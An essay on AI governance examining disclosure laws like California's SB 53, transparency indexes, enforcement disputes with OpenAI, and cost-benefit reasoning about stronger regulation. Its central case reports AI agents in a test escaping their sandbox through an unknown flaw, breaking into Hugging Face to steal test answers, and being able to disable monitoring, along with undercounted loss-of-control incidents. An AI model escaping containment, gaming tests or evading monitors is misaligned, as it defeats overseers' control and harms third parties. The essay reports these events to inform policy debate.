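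Self-regulation has worked better in nuclear power. American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, because they knew another accident at any plant could ruin them all. The institute inspects plants and compares their performance in front of other companies' executives. But it criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect, until the federal regulator shut the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. AI companies may share the utilities' fear that one accident will bring restrictions on everyone, but they compete much more directly, and no agency has comparable statutory authority over them.

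An AI organisation that could effectively keep a developer out of the market would probably need government supervision. In 2024 the appeals court in Washington temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling a brokerage firm before the federal securities regulator could review the decision, because the firm was likely to succeed in arguing that a private body can't have the final say over who stays in business. A supervising agency could protect a small developer from its larger rivals, but it could also press the organisation to punish a company the agency disliked, and outsiders might see only a private body disciplining a member.

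## What is lost when regulators can only require disclosure

Even when an auditor has verified a company's disclosures, the company still decides what to do with its model. A developer could report honestly that a new model helps novices make biological weapons and that its safeguards fail one time in twenty, then start selling it the same day. If the law required only disclosure, officials could read the report but could not stop the release. Some customers might leave, but most of the people an engineered pandemic would kill are not customers, so they could not put pressure on the company by taking their business elsewhere.

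Disclosure also depends on what the company chose to look for. An analysis for the California State Assembly noted that SB 53 sets no particular standards for the documents it requires. A developer that never tests whether its model deceives its supervisors therefore has no test results on deception to disclose. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, add that if a duty to report depends on a risk assessment for which the law sets no minimum, companies have a reason to skip the assessment or do it badly.

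A weak law may also make a stronger one less likely, because legislators can tell voters they have dealt with the problem.

### Two groups who want more

The AI Now Institute, a research group that criticises the power of the AI industry, worries most about a federal law that requires basic disclosures and stops states from adding stricter rules. It considers such a law "as harmful as no regulation itself" because it would legitimise what companies already do. The institute wants bans on the worst uses of AI, testing before and throughout a system's use, limits on how companies reuse people's data, and tougher antitrust enforcement.

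The FRONTIER Act would do part of what AI Now fears by permanently displacing state disclosure rules on catastrophic risk. But it also includes compulsory audits and a power to suspend models, which make it much stronger than the law AI Now warns about.

It is hard to test whether disclosure laws reduce the pressure for stronger regulation. After OpenAI's agents hacked another company in the summer of 2026, Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, asked Governor Newsom's office about his veto of SB 1047. A spokesperson replied that the question ignored his signing of SB 53, which is how AI Now would expect a politician to use a weak law. But SB 53 evidently did not end the argument. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, now asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

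Many AI safety advocates support disclosure laws but think they are far too slow. If companies will build systems that can do most AI research within a few years, a government that spends those years collecting reports may have no time left to act on them. Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, and OpenAI has released several major models since then. The law took effect in January 2026, and the state's first annual summary of incidents is due in 2027. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, told Mission Local that a government should plan its response before an attack comes. In early September, Bores, Scott Wiener and an Illinois legislator, all from states that had already passed disclosure laws, asked the leading companies to agree on a safety pact among themselves (KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026)).

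### What companies publish when no law requires it

The main measure of voluntary disclosure is *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton have published since 2023. The December 2025 edition scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, such as whether a company discloses basic facts about its model's size and design. Seven companies submitted their own reports. The researchers compiled the other six from public material and used an AI agent to look for anything they had missed.

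The average score was 41 in 2025, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. The 2024 and 2025 scores aren't directly comparable, because the researchers added new topics and made some indicators harder to satisfy. But a harder test doesn't easily explain why Mistral lost 37 points and Meta lost 29 while IBM and Writer improved. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

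*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) places five of the largest developers in the middle of its table, and suggests that big companies want to avoid a humiliating score but gain nothing from a very good one. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* concludes that disclosure depends on how much each company cares about it. This is a good argument for making disclosure compulsory, but the scores came out a few weeks before SB 53 took effect, so they offer little evidence about whether compulsory disclosure works. The next edition will allow a first comparison of scores from before and after the law.

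The Index also covers many topics unrelated to catastrophes, such as the sources of training data and the environmental impact of training. It measures how much a company reveals, so IBM's score of 95 does not mean that its models are safer than other companies' models.

### The first year of SB 53

Within weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a nonprofit watchdog, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of breaking it, though no court has found that any company has done so. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's published framework required extra safeguards to prevent such a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had not applied them.

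OpenAI answered that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and it believed this one could not. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the company had no definitive test of a model's independence. The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating.

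The second and simpler accusation concerns the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI published in May for legal purposes. The framework committed OpenAI to assigning each new model a risk tier from one to three in each of hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. According to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier for any of them. It instead assessed them under its older Preparedness Framework, which does not cover loss of control. OpenAI said it was confident that it complied. It may have assigned the tiers privately, in which case the dispute is about whether SB 53 obliged it to publish them.

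Outsiders could make these accusations only because OpenAI had to publish its framework, so the law partly worked. But under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, so the Midas Project can complain to journalists but can't ask a judge to rule on its claims. In August, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear" whether anyone was complying with the law.

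The frameworks may influence companies even without enforcement. In August, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused some internal work on Astra because the model had reached a critical threshold for hacking. OpenAI released Astra a few weeks later, and California had no say in whether the security was good enough by then.

### The hack that nobody had to report

The summer's hack was a much more serious test of the law. OpenAI was testing how well agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model could hack. It had turned off the agents' usual safeguards and put them in a sandbox, a computing environment that was supposed to have no internet connection. The agents found a previously unknown software flaw, got out, and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the test. Roughly 700 agents took part over about two and a half days. OpenAI did not realise its models were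 responsible until Hugging Face had detected the intrusion and reported it to the FBI.

A state official told California legislators on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Arnold and Llerena had explained in July why it might not. The hack caused no injuries or mass damage, so it could count only as a case of a model deceiving its developer to escape control. To qualify, the deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it, and it must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Each condition is debatable, and a company can often settle them only by doing the investigation that a report is supposed to start. New York and Illinois copied California's definition.

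The public found out anyway because Hugging Face announced the attack on July 16 and OpenAI admitted its part five days later. OpenAI also let researchers from METR and Redwood Research investigate, but it set the terms. They could examine only 18 days of activity, although OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May, and they agreed not to assess how well its safeguards or its response had worked.

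Wiener believes SB 1047 would have covered the incident. He is probably right about reporting, because the vetoed bill's definition of a safety incident included a model acting autonomously in ways no user had requested, if this increased the risk of serious harm. The bill is less likely to have prevented the incident. Its compulsory audits might have led OpenAI to build a better sandbox, but an auditor could easily have missed a software flaw that nobody knew about. A power to block releases would have made no difference, since one of the models was still unreleased and the attack happened during a test. To prevent the incident, regulators would have needed authority over what companies do internally, which is a much bigger power than licensing a product.

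### What officials did instead

Officials acted despite the limits of SB 53. On August 3, the attorneys general of 15 other states wrote to OpenAI about possible violations of consumer-protection and privacy law. In the letter, published by the Iowa Department of Justice (2026), they told OpenAI to preserve 11 categories of records, each beginning with "All materials relating in any way to". They also asked it to stop every internal test that prompts models to carry out advanced hacking until it could show that it ran them responsibly. OpenAI's carelessness justified some alarm, but developers learn from these tests that a model has become dangerous, so a long halt would have left both OpenAI and the public knowing less.

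California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and served a subpoena at the end of September (California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026)). He sued OpenAI on November 16 under the Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and also asked the court to end a "public nuisance" (Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026)). The state alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, then admitted to investigators that there had been more than 80. The state is seeking court orders, the profits from the alleged violations, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each of the two OpenAI entities it sued.

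If the figures are right, the gap between 80 and 27 is a strong argument for investigative powers, because no published document would have revealed it. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta also cited OpenAI's own October report that its agents could disable monitoring. A competitor's lawyers might well conclude from this that their client should publish less, which would disappoint people who hope that disclosure will make companies candid.

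OpenAI complained that the state had singled it out for a problem every major developer has. Anthropic and Meta had disclosed breakouts of their own within days. But a prosecutor has to bring the first case against some company, and Bonta still has to persuade a judge.

Legislators kept SB 53 narrow partly to limit officials' discretion. But when something went wrong, officials turned to broader laws, which raises a concern about abuse because the terms "unfair" and "nuisance" leave far more to their judgment than SB 53's list of duties does. A somewhat stronger AI statute, with a wider reporting duty and a defined power to investigate, might therefore be safer from abuse than a very weak one, if it made officials less likely to turn to the broader laws.

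### Disclosure in other industries

Compulsory disclosure has improved the behaviour of some industries. Since the late 1990s, American water utilities have had to report each year on the quality of their water, and large ones have had to mail the report to their customers. Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead studied 517 water systems in Massachusetts, using data from 1990 to 2003. They found that the mailing requirement cut large utilities' violations by 30 to 44%, and their more serious health violations by 40 to 57%. Customers couldn't switch suppliers, so the utilities were presumably worried about political pressure or embarrassment.

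Disclosure worked less well in heart surgery. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates for coronary bypass surgery by hospital and surgeon. David Dranove, Daniel Kessler, Mark McClellan and Mark Satterthwaite compared elderly heart patients in these states with those elsewhere. After publication, surgeons operated on healthier patients, while sicker patients had worse outcomes and cost more to treat. Other researchers have credited the reports with reducing deaths after surgery, but that measure excludes patients whom surgeons declined to operate on.

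AI developers can improve their results by choosing easier tests, much as surgeons could by choosing easier patients. Water utilities had less freedom because federal law specified which contaminants they had to test for and the legal limit for each. Even so, Bennear, Olmstead and Katrina Jessoe later found that some Massachusetts utilities took extra samples, which could keep the share that failed below the legal limit.

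The utilities that issued the water reports also had to meet binding standards. Exceeding a limit was already illegal, and regulators could order a utility to fix the problem, so the study shows what disclosure can add to ordinary regulation. SB 53 relies on disclosure without such standards. Legislators could at least require every developer to run a few common tests, though whoever chose the tests would gain some power over which models looked dangerous.

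### A simple comparison

The choice between disclosure alone and a stronger regime, such as one with a power to stop releases, involves comparing two kinds of harm. The stronger regime is worth having if

p × e × H > a × A + C

where p is the yearly chance of a disaster, e is the share of those disasters that the regime prevents beyond what disclosure would, and H is the harm one does. On the other side, a is the yearly chance that officials seriously abuse the regime, A is the cost of the abuse, and C is the yearly cost of any extra concentration of power in a few companies.

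Suppose that p is 1%, e is 0.3, H is 1,000, a is 5%, A is 40 and C is 0.5, with H, A and C in the same arbitrary unit. The regime then prevents 0.01 × 0.3 × 1,000 = 3 units of harm a year and imposes 0.05 × 40 + 0.5 = 2.5, so it is just worth having. These numbers are invented, and fairly small changes to them would reverse the conclusion.

| Change to the assumptions | Harm prevented | Cost | Worth having? |
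|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 2.5 | Yes |
| The regime prevents half as many disasters (e = 0.15) | 1.5 | 2.5 | No |
| Companies capture the regulator (e = 0.2, C = 1) | 2 | 3 | No |
| Disaster is three times as likely (p = 3%) | 9 | 2.5 | Yes |
| Abuse is three times as likely (a = 15%) | 3 | 6.5 | No |

A captured regulator protects large companies from competition and also prevents fewer disasters, so people who count only the lost competition underestimate the harm.

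Hardly anyone in this debate denies that abuse and disasters both matter. People mostly disagree about how large these risks are and how much regulation would help. Safety advocates who expect very capable systems soon think the probability of disaster is high, and often that the harm would be enormous. Ball sees a high risk of abuse because he expects interest groups to take over any agency, and he doubts that officials are competent enough to prevent much harm. AI Now thinks companies already have far too much power and that disclosure prevents very little, so it sees more room for a stronger regime to help.

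How the law is written can also change these numbers. If a narrow definition of danger and quick review by a judge reduced the chance of abuse from 5% to 2%, the cost would fall to 1.3, and the regime would be worth having even if it prevented only half as many disasters as first assumed. But strict limits might also make the power slower to use and less effective, and nobody has good data on either effect.

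The formula works poorly for the worst outcomes. If H is human extinction, almost any regime passes, however small p is. Winter and Bullock are wary of this kind of reasoning because powerful AI might also prevent a catastrophe, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war, in which case a regime that delays AI would do more harm than the formula assumes. The harm from abuse could be just as extreme if a government used its control over AI to make itself impossible to remove.

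### Whether to wait and learn

Defenders of disclosure reply that it is meant as a first step. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which acting early may entrench bad policies and acting late may leave people exposed. SB 53 is supposed to ease the dilemma by producing evidence for later laws. The report accepts that California will need to go beyond SB 53, with better ways of evaluating models, fuller incident reports, and a response to AI that fully automates AI research. Ball advised on the report before he joined OpenAI, and one of its authors now works for Anthropic.

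The other reply is that governments rarely give up a power once they have it. In his 2025 interview with Wiblin, Ball said that "regulation invites path dependency" and worried that rules could bring about the outcome they were meant to prevent. For example, a licensing system designed to stop AI from escaping human control might eliminate open models, which could turn out to be the best protection against overly powerful companies. He thought that transparency rules and whistleblower protection would help in almost any future. He also agreed that catastrophic risks are the kind government is best placed to handle, so his objection is mainly about timing.

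Extending the example shows that these two replies depend on each other. Suppose e is equally likely to be 0.45 or 0.15, and nobody knows which. A government that adopts the strong regime now and can never repeal it gains 0.5 units a year on average. A government that waits a year learns the true value from what companies disclose, and adopts the regime only if e is 0.45. It then gains 2 units a year if e is 0.45 and nothing if e is 0.15, for an average of 1. On average, it loses 0.5 by waiting, makes up the loss in the second year, and is ahead from the third.

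Waiting a year before giving regulators powers beyond disclosure makes sense only because strong powers are hard to withdraw. If they were easy to repeal, governments would do better to adopt them at once and drop them if they proved useless. Waiting also makes sense only if governments learn something useful from disclosure during that year and the danger isn't concentrated in it. A safety advocate who expects the decisive AI systems in 2027 can accept this reasoning and still oppose waiting because the danger would come too soon.

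Legislators learned a great deal from the Hugging Face episode, but their information came from the victim, a voluntary confession and a subpoena rather than from a report that SB 53 required. Arnold and Llerena would lower the reporting threshold so that companies have to report surprising or alarming incidents before anyone is hurt. They would also require regular reports on unreleased models and let agencies update the rules and investigate serious incidents. To ease the burden on companies, most reports could be filed later and kept confidential, sometimes without the company's name. California officials would learn much more this way, but they would also gain some of the discretion that the legislature had avoided giving them.

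A weak law can also be as hard to change as a strong one. If Congress passed a modest disclosure rule and permanently barred the states from going further, the country might be stuck with it for years. People who worry about path dependency should therefore dislike early preemption about as much as early licensing, as Winter and Bullock do.

### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock's "Radical Optionality" (April 2026) is the most developed attempt at a middle position. It assumes that AI might bring a change as large as the Industrial Revolution within ten years, that nobody knows what form the change will take, that governments will have to oversee a technology with such military importance, and that building the capacity to do this well takes years. It concludes that governments should avoid burdensome rules for now and spend almost without limit on preparing to regulate. Even a measure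 with a 95% chance of being useless is worth paying for, the paper argues, because the stakes are so high and the money comes from taxpayers rather than at the expense of innovation.

Winter and Bullock would first require companies to publish information that wouldn't harm competition or security, and to send more sensitive information to a federal agency that can protect it. They don't think this would be a heavy burden, and they estimate that a reporting rule proposed under President Biden would have required about five companies to send one email every few months. Once these requirements were working, independent auditors would check whether each company's safety plan was adequate and whether the company followed it.

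Winter and Bullock would have the government hire many more experts than it currently needs, and perhaps keep a reserve of people from industry to call on in an emergency. Congress would give the Commerce Department's testing centre a permanent legal basis and more money. They note that Britain gives its AI Security Institute about ten times what the centre gets now. They would also protect employees who report serious dangers even when no law has been broken, and set voluntary standards for protecting models from theft.

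Their proposal does fairly well on the concentration test because it costs companies little, but it is harder to judge on the abuse test. They accept that regulators who are given a power may see too many problems as reasons to use it, and they deliberately left out broader emergency powers, citing the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. But they consider powers to gather information unlikely to be abused, which seems a little too relaxed after Missouri's attorney general used one to question how chatbots ranked presidents.

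One reason to let an agency decide which developers count as "frontier" is that figures in a statute go out of date. California's SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months of its veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. A flexible definition solves this problem but lets officials decide whom to regulate, a power California's legislators chose to keep for themselves.

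Winter and Bullock rely mainly on oversight by Congress and the White House to restrain the agencies. This would help against an overzealous official, but not against a president who wants to punish a company, and President Trump himself ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. In July, Bullock (2026) published a shorter version of the argument and admitted that he could not promise there would be no abuse. A reader replied that the Supreme Court had just ruled that members of the Federal Trade Commission, a traditionally independent regulator, serve at the president's pleasure. The ruling makes it harder to build an expert agency that the White House can't direct.

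The proposal also leaves open when preparation should end and regulation begin. Winter and Bullock suggest rules that take effect only after a specified event. Congress could, for instance, give officials a power to suspend models that takes effect only once independent testers confirm a named capability. Nobody could abuse the power before then. But legislators would have to choose the trigger carefully, because some obvious ones have already been met. If the trigger had been a model that can carry out advanced cyberattacks by itself, OpenAI's own rating of Astra suggests that the power would have taken effect by September 2026.
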